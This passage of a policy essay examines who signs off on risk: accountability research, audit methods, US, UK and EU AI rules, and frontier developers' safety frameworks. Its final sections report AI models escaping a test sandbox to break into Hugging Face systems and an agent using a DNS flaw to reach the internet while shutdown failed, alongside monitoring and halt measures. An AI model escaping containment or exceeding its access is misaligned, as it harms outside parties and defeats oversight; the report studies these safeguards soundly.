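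A signature also doesn't prove what the signer knew. Richard Scrushy, the former chief executive of HealthSouth, was the first to face trial under the certification rules. In 2005, a jury acquitted him of charges over a $2.7 billion accounting fraud, even though five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

Britain took a broader approach with the Senior Managers Regime, which began in banking in 2016. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If something goes wrong in an area the statement covers, regulators can act against a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

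In the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), about 95 percent of surveyed firms reported a positive effect on individual behavior. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the firms were answering their own regulator and the survey had no comparison group.

One enforcement case closely resembles the Pentagon's cloud audit. In 2018, TSB Bank moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023, the regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to supervise the supplier. TSB had relied on the supplier's assurance of readiness without challenging it enough. The fine came too late to protect those customers, but it gives other managers a reason to question such assurances.

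### When being answerable improves judgment

Psychologists can vary accountability while keeping everything else the same. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and found that accountability does not reliably improve thinking. It works best when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to someone who:

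- has views they don't know
- cares about accuracy
- cares more about how they reached the decision than about a particular outcome
- is reasonably well informed
- has a legitimate reason to ask

People tend to shift their judgments toward what they know their audience wants. If they make up their minds first and learn afterward that they are accountable, they tend to defend their decision. Accountability can also make them give weight to irrelevant details. Much of this research used students making low-stakes judgments, so the effects could be larger or smaller for someone deciding whether an aircraft should fly.

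The airline can meet most of these conditions with little effort. It could tell the director in advance that the chief inspector will pick some decisions at random each month and ask for the reasoning behind them. The chief operating officer should not call beforehand to say how important the flight is.

The effect of accountability also depends on what people are accountable for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes made mistakes. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors than the others, but accountability for other parts of the job, such as response time, did not have this benefit. Signing may therefore not make a director more careful if they have to answer mainly for late departures.

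Moving the signature elsewhere on the form does not seem to help. *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) reported that people were more honest when they signed at the top. In its field experiment, customers of a car insurer who did so reported about 10 percent more miles driven. In 2020, the original team and two colleagues published six new studies with about 5,800 participants and found no effect. In 2021, the research blog Data Colada presented strong evidence that the insurance data were fabricated, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper. The replications tested only where people sign, so they do not show that signatures have no effect.

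### What a second checker adds

The airline also relies on the chief inspector to check each request. A second person can catch errors only by repeating the check.

Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The hospital required a second nurse to check 3,563 of these doses. The second nurse worked independently for only about 1 percent of them, and usually already knew the first nurse's answer. Such checks were not associated with fewer errors than a single nurse's check. The study was observational, so differences between the doses could have hidden a small benefit.

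Knowing about another check can also make a person less careful. For *Lean Back or Lean In?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch asked 42 people to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half of them believed a robot had already inspected the boards. This group found an average of 3.3 of the five defects the robot missed toward the end of the task, while people working alone found 4.2. The experiment was small, and its participants were not professional inspectors.

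The chief inspector should estimate the risk before seeing the maintenance manager's estimate. If the estimates differ, the director should see both. An auditor can check how often they differ, since two people who never disagree may not be working independently.

### What an auditor can measure

Search warrants offer unusually good data on how carefully people examine what they sign. In Utah, police submit warrant applications through an electronic system that records when a judge opens each one and when the judge decides. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analyzed more than 33,000 of these applications. Judges approved over 93 percent on first submission and 98 percent eventually. The median review took three minutes, and one review in ten ended in approval within 60 seconds.

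An adult reads about 240 words a minute, or about 720 words in three minutes. De Figueiredo and colleagues compared review times with the length of the applications and concluded that judges had not read many of the applications carefully or in full. Members of the Utah judiciary dispute the study's conclusions, according to KSL NewsRadio (2026).

An experienced judge can review an application quickly without being careless by skipping standard wording. Workload may also partly explain the quick reviews, since the same judges handle arrest warrants and bail decisions during their shifts. But a long reading time is weaker evidence of care than a short one is of haste, because the recorded time includes any period when the application is open but the judge isn't reading it. The airline's software should record whether the director opened the inspection records as well as the one-page summary.

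Conditions on an approval are another sign that somebody has thought about the risk. In one case the DoD OIG reviewed, an authorizing official approved a military communications system for one year instead of the full three. A director who adds "monitor closely" to every form has done little more than sign it, so an auditor should check whether conditions vary with the hazard and whether anybody enforces them.

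The auditor could test attention more directly by planting a request with a serious defect, such as a test result for the wrong pump, and seeing whether the director notices. The director should know that such tests happen but not which requests are fake, and the software must prevent the approval of a fake request from releasing a real aircraft. Airport security uses a similar method, adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

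If the director caught all of ten planted defects, the auditor could be 95 percent confident only that the director misses fewer than about 26 percent of similar ones. The tests would still be useful, partly because they give the director practice. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 image in 100 did. A director who almost never sees a bad request may similarly stop expecting one.

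For each refusal, the auditor should also check whether the decision stood, whether somebody else later signed, and whether the person who refused lost duties, pay or a promotion. There may be too few refusals for statistics, so the auditor should interview staff as well, including those who wanted to refuse but didn't. In 2018, British regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. If staff believe that managers will try to identify whoever objected, a file with no objections is weak evidence that nobody had any.

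### Fifty approvals in a row

Suppose the director has approved the last 50 requests, which is about six months' worth. Independent experts estimate that 8 percent of requests deserve refusal. If that is also true of the requests that reach the director, and they are independent of one another, the chance that a signer who catches every bad one would approve 50 in a row is

(1 − 0.08)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.015, or about 1.5 percent.

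A signer who catches half of the bad requests would have about a 13 percent chance of producing the same record, while one who approves everything would always produce it. The record is therefore about 8 times as likely to come from a signer who approves everything as from one who catches half, and about 65 times as likely as from a perfectly careful signer.

The director can reasonably reply that staff fix or withdraw weak requests before they arrive. If this reduces the share of bad requests from 8 percent to 1 percent, a perfectly careful signer has about a 61 percent chance of approving 50 in a row. The auditor can then learn almost nothing from the record. The run of approvals might even be a sign of success, because staff who expect a strict signer have a reason to prepare better requests.

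To test the reply, the auditor needs more than the final decisions:

| Evidence | If staff remove weak requests first | If weak requests reach a director who approves everything |
|---|---|---|
| Early drafts and withdrawn requests | Staff corrected or withdrew most of the flawed ones | Most flawed drafts went forward unchanged |
| Second review of approved requests | About 1 in 100 deserved refusal | About 8 in 100 deserved refusal |
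| Planted defects | A careful director catches most of them | The director approves them |

The second reviewers should not know what the director decided. Suppose they examine all 50 approved requests, and the auditor treats two or more bad ones as a warning. This rule has about a 92 percent chance of producing a warning if 8 percent of approved requests are bad, and about a 9 percent chance of producing a false warning if only 1 percent are bad.

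A clean second review doesn't prove that the director reads anything. If the staff are excellent and the director is careless, the signature adds no protection, and nobody will notice until the staff make a mistake. Only the planted defects can distinguish this situation from one in which both are careful.

Comparing signers can also help. Suppose two deputies each handle 50 requests, assigned by shift, and all five refusals come from the same deputy. If both were equally strict and the requests were similar, a split that uneven would happen about 6 percent of the time. The auditor should also check whether staff hold difficult requests until the more lenient deputy is on duty.

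De Figueiredo and colleagues could not run the full set of comparisons in Utah. They had no independent estimate of how many applications deserved refusal, and the state did not systematically keep the text of applications that judges refused or police withdrew. The airline should keep every draft, withdrawal and refusal at least as long as it keeps approvals.

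## Judging government and military rules for AI

The hypothetical airline can write its own rules about who signs, but public bodies and companies that sell AI in regulated markets have to follow rules set by others. US civilian agencies need a signature but have wide freedom to choose the signer, while the Pentagon names the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon. Britain's defense ministry gives senior officers responsibility for AI. The European Union requires a judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable, but does not specify who in a company makes it.

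### The signature that US civilian agencies need

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets AI policy for civilian agencies. Its current policy, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), is a memo known as M-25-21. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) still relied on it in August 2026, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026).

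The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, controlling the movement of vehicles and screening people for federal jobs. The memo does not cover national security systems.

Before an agency deploys high-impact AI, it must complete an impact assessment. This covers the AI's purpose, data, possible effects and costs, a schedule for reassessment, and the results of an independent review. It ends with risk acceptance, "supported by a signature from the individual accepting the risk". A civilian agency therefore can't properly deploy high-impact AI unless somebody has signed to accept the risk or the agency has used one of the exceptions.

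OMB's rule on evidence is fairly strong. The independent reviewer must be someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI, and the agency must give the reviewer's comments to the signer. That would help prevent a repeat of the Challenger launch, when the official who made the decision never heard about the engineers' objections. But the rule covers only the reviewer's comments, so a developer with doubts has no similar right to have them put before the signer.

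OMB's rule on rank is much looser. It wants officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to accept risk, and encourages agencies to choose people who are accountable for what the AI is supposed to achieve. These officials can often delay a project or pay for a fix, but they also want the project to succeed. Unlike the FAA, OMB does not reserve decisions about the highest risks for senior officials. It has only one high-impact category, so the same rule covers an AI that sorts loan applications and one that steers a truck.

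The signature also covers the use of a system, not each override. Suppose a federal agency used the airline's maintenance AI on its firefighting aircraft. Someone would sign before the AI went into service, but supervisors could override its holds and release aircraft every night without another signature, unless the agency wrote its own rule requiring one.

OMB requires agencies to monitor high-impact AI and reassess it after a significant change to the system or to how people use it. An agency must safely stop using AI that does not meet the minimum requirements. But OMB's memo sets no expiry date for a risk acceptance, so a signature could remain valid for years if nobody decided that a change was significant.

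According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), accountability for AI will "mirror the existing process for using government IT" instead of adding new layers of approval. OMB treats authorizing a computer system to operate and accepting the AI's risk as separate decisions. Agencies may still carry over old habits from IT approvals, such as leaving documents unread, as in the Pentagon's cloud audit.

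### Waivers and pilots

OMB regulates waivers more tightly than it regulates risk acceptance. Only an agency's Chief AI Officer can waive a minimum requirement for high-impact AI, and the officer can't delegate the decision. The officer must assess the particular system and determine in writing that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. The officer must also report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and confirm every year that it is still valid, and the agency must publish a summary.

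A waiver has a designated signer, a yearly renewal and a public record, while an ordinary risk acceptance needs only a signature. The impact assessment is itself one of the minimum requirements, so a Chief AI Officer could presumably waive it, along with the signature it contains.

Chief AI Officers also have a conflict of interest. The White House wants them to be "change agents and AI advocates", so the official who can waive a safeguard is also responsible for getting the agency to use more AI. For a similar reason, the Columbia board objected to letting the shuttle program control its own waivers.

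Pilot programs are exempt from the minimum requirements if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies them. OMB sets no maximum scale or duration. Agencies are only expected to let people opt out when possible and to apply the usual safeguards where practicable. An airline that copied this exemption should cap the number of aircraft and weeks before the trial starts.

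Agencies can also write broader waivers into their own rules. A Department of Homeland Security directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's Chief AI Officer waive any of its requirements, including bans such as the one on improper large-scale surveillance, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that such a waiver needs no independent review or public notice and has no expiry date.

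The department does require waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's reporting and yearly renewal should still apply when the officer waives one of OMB's own requirements. It is less clear whether they apply when the officer lifts a ban that the department wrote itself. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, told FedScoop that a capable officer could write a justification that explained away almost any conflict. The National Archives is more restrictive and allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

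### What the agencies' inventories show

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to bring their high-impact AI into compliance or stop using it. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* compared what agencies said with the inventories of AI uses they have to publish:

| Agency | What it did |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in all nine risk fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and withdrew four others from deployment |
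| Labor | Reported that its only high-impact use met every requirement |
| NASA | Said its only high-impact use had proper safeguards, but listed monitoring as unfinished and the independent review as not completed |
| Energy | Relabeled two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabeled a records system, and had not met every requirement for its one deployed high-impact use |
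| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Transportation, Commerce | Had not posted updated inventories |

The wider federal record is also incomplete. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses among the more than 3,600 AI uses in agencies' 2025 inventories. More than 85 percent of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information about safeguards. Agencies began publishing the inventories in January 2026, before the April compliance deadline, so the gaps don't prove that agencies missed it. A blank field can also mean that an agency did the work but didn't report it.

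Relabeling is harder to judge. Energy may have corrected a mistake, since a general office assistant may well not be high-impact. But once an agency removes the label, the use no longer needs the assessment, the independent review or the signature. Agencies decided that 110 uses in the presumed high-impact categories were not high-impact, about one for every four they labeled high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

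The reason many agencies gave was that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that this is hard to determine because AI usually informs a person who then decides. She thinks it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision process at all.

OMB states that AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it. But in practice, an agency can cite a human reviewer as evidence that the AI is not the principal basis for a decision. Even a reviewer who approves nearly everything can then help exempt the system from the rules that would have required someone to accept its risk.

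Federal hiring shows how this could happen. OMB presumes that AI used for pre-employment screening is high-impact. But FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports August advice from the Office of Personnel Management that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside that category. That may be right for a tool that checks forms for missing pages, but it would be hard to defend for one that ranks applicants if recruiters almost always follow the ranking. An agency could check this by measuring how often recruiters depart from it.

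In September, the Small Business Administration's inspector general also called for better classification of AI uses, after the agency had identified none as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

Formal waivers are rare. FedScoop found one at the Energy Department, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The Chief AI Officer had waived the independent review, although the department had labeled the tool as not high-impact and so did not need a waiver. The small number of waivers is weak evidence of compliance, because an agency can remove all the requirements by relabeling a system as not high-impact.

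The public can't check the signatures either. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) directs agencies to report whether they completed an impact assessment and an independent review, but no field records who accepted the risk, at what rank or when. OMB could fix this by adding fields for the signer's job title and the date of signing.

Staff shortages may weaken the human oversight that OMB also requires. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, Will (2026) reports that an Agriculture Department technology official in October called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts. If an agency can't staff the oversight that the signer relied on when accepting the residual risk, it should treat that acceptance as void.

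### Who approves an autonomous weapon

The Pentagon's rules for weapons are more specific about rank. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every attack. In a Modern War Institute essay, Michael Santoro calls the judgment wording "deliberately flexible", since it leaves open where and how people exercise that judgment.

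The approvals are much less flexible. Weapons that the directive covers need a senior review at two stages, in addition to the normal weapons review, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains:

| Stage | Officials who must approve |
|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under secretary for policy, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and under secretary for research and engineering |
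| Before fielding | Under secretary for policy, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and under secretary for acquisition and sustainment |

All three officials have to agree at each stage, so any of them can stop the weapon. In Wang and Liu's terms, each is a separate responsibility anchor. The vice chairman can speak for the forces that will use the weapon, somewhat as a user representative does, but none of the three represents civilians it might harm. The early review is valuable because rejecting a weapon then wastes less than rejecting it after years of development.

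The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". This lets one person set aside a process that normally needs three officials, and that is most likely to happen when there has been little time for testing. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a significant loophole. Some emergency route is reasonable, since troops under drone attack may need a new defense within weeks. It would be safer to give each waiver an end date and require the full review by then.

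The thin public record makes it hard to tell how well the review works. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it, and the Congressional Research Service knew of none that had. Breaking Defense pointed out that either no weapon had met the criteria or any that did had received a waiver. By 2023, the Pentagon's statements had become more ambiguous. None of these accounts names a weapon that the three officials approved or refused, so outsiders can't tell whether the officials have ever stopped one.

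The directive is also under revision. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days (by September 3) and to review it every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. It argues that the Pentagon should also treat the software connecting the steps of an attack as a weapon system in its own right. Otherwise, officials could review a drone carefully and overlook the software that chooses its target.

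The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego quotes the memorandum's aim to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego, a Democrat, warned the Pentagon against shortening tests or weakening commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* supports a more limited update to the directive's definitions. Regular revision makes sense for a technology that changes this quickly. For risk acceptance, what matters in any new edition is whether it keeps both reviews, who can waive them and whether a waiver expires.

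### Britain's senior officers for AI

Britain's Ministry of Defence published Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. It applies the ministry's five ethical principles for AI: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Each main defense organization appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee how it puts the principles into practice.

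This resembles Thompson's proposal to make particular people responsible for the structure of an organization. An officer who sees every AI project can notice when several teams rely on the same weak test, which the manager of one project could easily miss. But overseeing an organization's use of AI is different from accepting the risk of one system on a particular day.

For military aircraft, the duty holder remains personally accountable for the risk to life, whether or not the aircraft uses AI. This role can complement the AI officer's. The AI officer should examine a recruitment tool that unfairly rejects applicants, but a duty holder would have no reason to, because the tool doesn't endanger anyone's life. If an AI on an aircraft raises both kinds of concern, the two officers need to agree beforehand who can stop its use. Otherwise, each could assume that the other had accepted the risk.

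### What the EU AI Act leaves to the provider

The EU's AI Act mainly regulates products and their uses, and it excludes AI used only for military, defense or national security purposes. Its strictest general requirements apply to "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems for hiring, education and credit scoring.

Article 9 requires a risk management process throughout the life of a high-risk system. Under Article 9(5), the remaining risk, both from each hazard and overall, must be "judged to be acceptable". The provider, usually the company that develops the AI or sells it under its own name, must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. It then adds controls for the risks it can't eliminate, and gives information and, where appropriate, training to the organizations that will use the AI. The US military ranks safeguards in a similar order.

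The provider makes the judgment, and Article 9 does not name an official, set a rank or define "acceptable". Suppose a company sells software that screens job applications, and its tests show that the software wrongly rejects 2 percent of qualified applicants. Either a product manager or the chief executive could judge that acceptable. No one representing the rejected applicants has to agree. Van Lier and colleagues raise a related problem when they ask who can legitimately choose an AI's values if not everybody affected can take part.

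The act does require a signature on the provider's declaration that the system conforms to the law, along with the signer's name and job title. The provider must also set out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. But the signer declares that the provider met the legal requirements, and someone else may have judged the risk. For many high-risk uses, the provider does its own conformity assessment. Regulators can investigate later and impose fines, which gives the provider a reason to be careful.

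Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for automation bias and decide not to use it. These people must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to stop it safely with a button or similar procedure.

These powers cover both kinds of override. A recruiter who halts the screening software uses a stopping override, while one who puts forward an applicant it rejected uses a permitting override. The act does not require anyone to separately accept the risk of a permitting override. That is sensible for a job interview, but less so for medical software that has blocked a dangerous dose. Organizations that use high-risk AI must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but they can choose how senior those people are.

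The act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. Separate confirmation avoids the weakness of the nurses' double checks.

As passed in 2024, the act set these requirements to apply from August 2, 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2027 for AI in certain regulated products. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. On that timetable, neither article is binding yet in December 2026.

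### Flexible rules or fixed ranks

Speed is the main argument for flexible rules. Veterans Affairs uses AI to help find nodules in lung scans, and slow approval could cause doctors to miss cancers they might have caught. Brookings adds that AI changes so quickly that a pilot project may be obsolete before an agency can expand it. Similarly, in September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a command for autonomous warfare partly because the Pentagon was buying technology too slowly, according to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026).

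AI also has too many uses for one scale to fit them all easily. The military matrix, for example, offers no obvious way to compare an injury with 1,000 wrongly refused benefit claims. Officials close to the work may understand such harms better than a distant executive.

Fixing the rank of the official who must accept a risk makes it harder for an agency to pick someone just because they are willing to sign. If the agency can decide what the "lowest appropriate level" is after a project has started, it can choose someone whose career depends on the project. A fixed rank also means that serious risks go to officials who can pay to reduce them, and it lets auditors check whether the right person signed.

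The argument from variety is stronger than the argument from speed, because agencies need different safeguards and ways of rating harm. But naming the signer in advance can save time, since staff don't have to work out who has the authority when a request arrives. OMB already specifies who can grant a waiver and requires Chief AI Officers at the larger agencies to hold senior posts.

Requiring a senior executive to sign off on every high-impact use would still be a mistake. The 41 agencies that reported average about 11 such uses each, but most of the 445 are at Veterans Affairs. One executive there would have to sign more than four times a week if each acceptance needed yearly renewal. OMB could instead require a senior signature only for AI that might kill someone or wrongly deny essential services to many people, and let officials closer to the work accept the risk of other uses.

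### The four regimes compared

| Regime | Who judges the remaining risk | Does the required rank rise with the risk? | Main weakness for risk acceptance | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US civilian agencies, M-25-21 | An agency official, who must sign | No. OMB prefers the lowest appropriate level. | Agencies can avoid the signature by deciding that a use is not high-impact | Compliance deadline passed on April 3, 2026 |
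| US military, Directive 3000.09 | Three named senior officials at each of two stages | Partly. Covered weapons need the senior review. | One official can waive the review, and the public can't see how it works | 2023 edition, with an update ordered by September 3, 2026 |
| British military, JSP 936 | Duty holders for risk to life in aviation, alongside senior officers who oversee AI | Yes for aviation, where duty holders refer risks they can't make tolerable upward | Two officers may each assume that the other has accepted the risk | Published in November 2024 |
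| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 14 | The provider | No rank specified | The company selling the AI judges whether its risk is acceptable | Due to apply from December 2027 or August 2028 under the delay agreed in May 2026 |

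## Judging how frontier AI developers accept risk

Under the EU's AI Act, the company selling a high-risk AI system judges whether the system's remaining risk is acceptable. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, make the same kind of judgment. Their models could help someone plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and many of the people at risk will never have used them.

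Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have each published a frontier safety framework, a policy that describes how the company looks for catastrophic risks, what safeguards it will add and when it will hold a model back. Halting a training run is a stopping override, and restarting a run that a safeguard has stopped is a permitting override, like the airline's release of one aircraft but on a far larger scale.

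### Who decides at each company

OpenAI is fairly clear about who accepts the remaining risk. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends the safeguards a model needs. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, approves or rejects the recommendation and accepts any risk that remains. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

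The other three companies divide the work differently:

| Developer | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can object | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | The board can reverse the decision | Test results and safeguards, when a model launches |
| Anthropic | Staff who report on the model's capabilities and safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust hear of a decision before release but don't have to approve it | Key information about tests and release |
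| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare the safety case | An internal governance body, such as its AGI Safety Council | No outsider has a right to object | Test results. It aims to tell governments about serious risks it has not controlled. |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model before and after adding safeguards | Executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | The board and internal auditors have general oversight | Information about capabilities and limitations |

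The last three rows reflect frameworks from 2025, and developers revise these documents often. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of people with no financial stake in the company who choose some of its directors.

All four companies assign the decision to someone near the top. That avoids a weakness of US civilian agencies, which can let a junior official accept the risk of a dangerous system. But the executives who accept the risk are also responsible for the company's growth, and nobody of equal rank outside the business has to agree. Microsoft and OpenAI also let executives delegate the decision without setting a minimum rank for the delegate.

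Google DeepMind's arrangement has a different problem, because a council that approves a safety case spreads accountability across its members unless it names one of them to sign.

Anthropic names two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, but their decisions may not be independent. If the chief executive can dismiss the officer, Wang and Liu would probably count only one responsibility anchor.

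The first version of OpenAI's framework already gave the board the power to overrule the company's executives. A review of that version on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, welcomed this as a rare commitment by an AI developer. The power works only if directors learn about a decision in time and know enough to question it, unlike the officials who approved Challenger's launch.

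The group that supplies the evidence matters too. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had in July disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A reorganization could weaken the advice reaching the chief executive even if the decision-makers stayed the same.

### How researchers graded the frameworks

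The most detailed comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It scores 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives reasons and supporting passages for each of the 780 scores.

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Highest overall score (Anthropic) | 34% |
| Median overall score | 18% |
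| Lowest overall score (Cohere) | 8% |
| Median score for risk governance | 20% |
| Risk governance, taking the best score any company got on each criterion | 75% |

Risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, had the widest gap between the median and the best existing practice. Companies could therefore improve a great deal by copying one another, without waiting for better science.

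Few companies had anyone like the airline's chief inspector. Anthropic scored 75 percent on having a dedicated executive risk officer. Microsoft, Cohere and G42, an Emirati company, each scored 25 percent for mentioning a related role, and the median score was zero. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto. OpenAI's framework is more specific about who approves a release, but naming a final decision-maker does not give anyone else the right to insist on a pause.

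The scores measure what companies promise in writing, so a careful company with a vague policy could score badly. The researchers work at SaferAI and took their ideal from a framework that people there had helped write. Other experts might weight the criteria differently. But readers can check the scores against the passages the researchers quote, and a company that has a risk officer could easily say so in writing.

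Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. The US military's definition of acceptable risk is just as circular, but the military at least specifies who decides. An auditor has almost nothing to test when a company leaves both the standard and the decision-maker vague.

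### How OpenAI judges the remaining risk

OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It sorts a model's abilities into three tiers for each of several dangers. In cyber offense, for example, a tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

Staff compare test results with the tiers and add a safety margin. OpenAI treats a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. This practice resembles the military rule for untested software, under which missing evidence raises the rating.

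The company then documents why it considers the risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. These conditions are similar to the cancellation clause in the airline's acceptance record, but the company's acceptance has no end date. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update its report on its most capable models, and it can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

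OpenAI's threshold for harm is much higher than the US military's. OpenAI includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in one incident. The military calls a mishap Catastrophic if it could kill one person or cost $10 million. The higher threshold may suit a product with hundreds of millions of users, some of whom will come to harm whatever the company does. But the framework may leave out many serious accidents that fall below the threshold, so somebody else in the company has to be responsible for those.

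At OpenAI, a higher tier brings stronger safeguards but does not change who signs, so a tier 1 model and a tier 3 model can both go to the same leadership. In the military, a higher rating brings in a more senior official and a user representative. OpenAI could require a second person's agreement at tier 3 without changing how it tests models.

### The breach that began before release

A release decision can come too late to control the risk. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped an isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation, reached the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The main model involved was for internal research and OpenAI had no plans to release it, so outsiders were exposed to the risk before anyone had to decide whether the model was safe for them.

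In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it responded by immediately stopping some research work, then pausing reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also held back its largest planned training run.

Another reason for the slowdown was that OpenAI thought Astra, a model then in development, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level until it had better safeguards. Fortune calls this the company's first pause of any development over safety. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating.

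The commitment therefore had some effect, though the pause was partial. Some of Astra's training and testing continued because it already met the new security requirements, while much of the rest was put on hold.

### Who may order a halt

Under the August rules, the monitoring system would page the safety, security and research teams if it detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams could not establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity, and they did not need the chief executive's permission to do so.

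A second incident, on September 20, tested the arrangement. An agent in training used a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours after the alert, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

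If OpenAI classed the alert as top priority, the run lasted five times as long as the August rule allowed. Assigning the duty to three teams may have contributed, because each could have expected another to act. The published timeline does not establish this. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1.

The company has since built a faster way to stop its models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system works where the models run, so it doesn't depend on each researcher remembering to include a stop function. If the system fails, the models' output stops too.

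The airline wanted that last feature for expired acceptances, so that the risky activity ends by default when the safeguard is missing. The feature also protects against the kind of failure that occurred in September.

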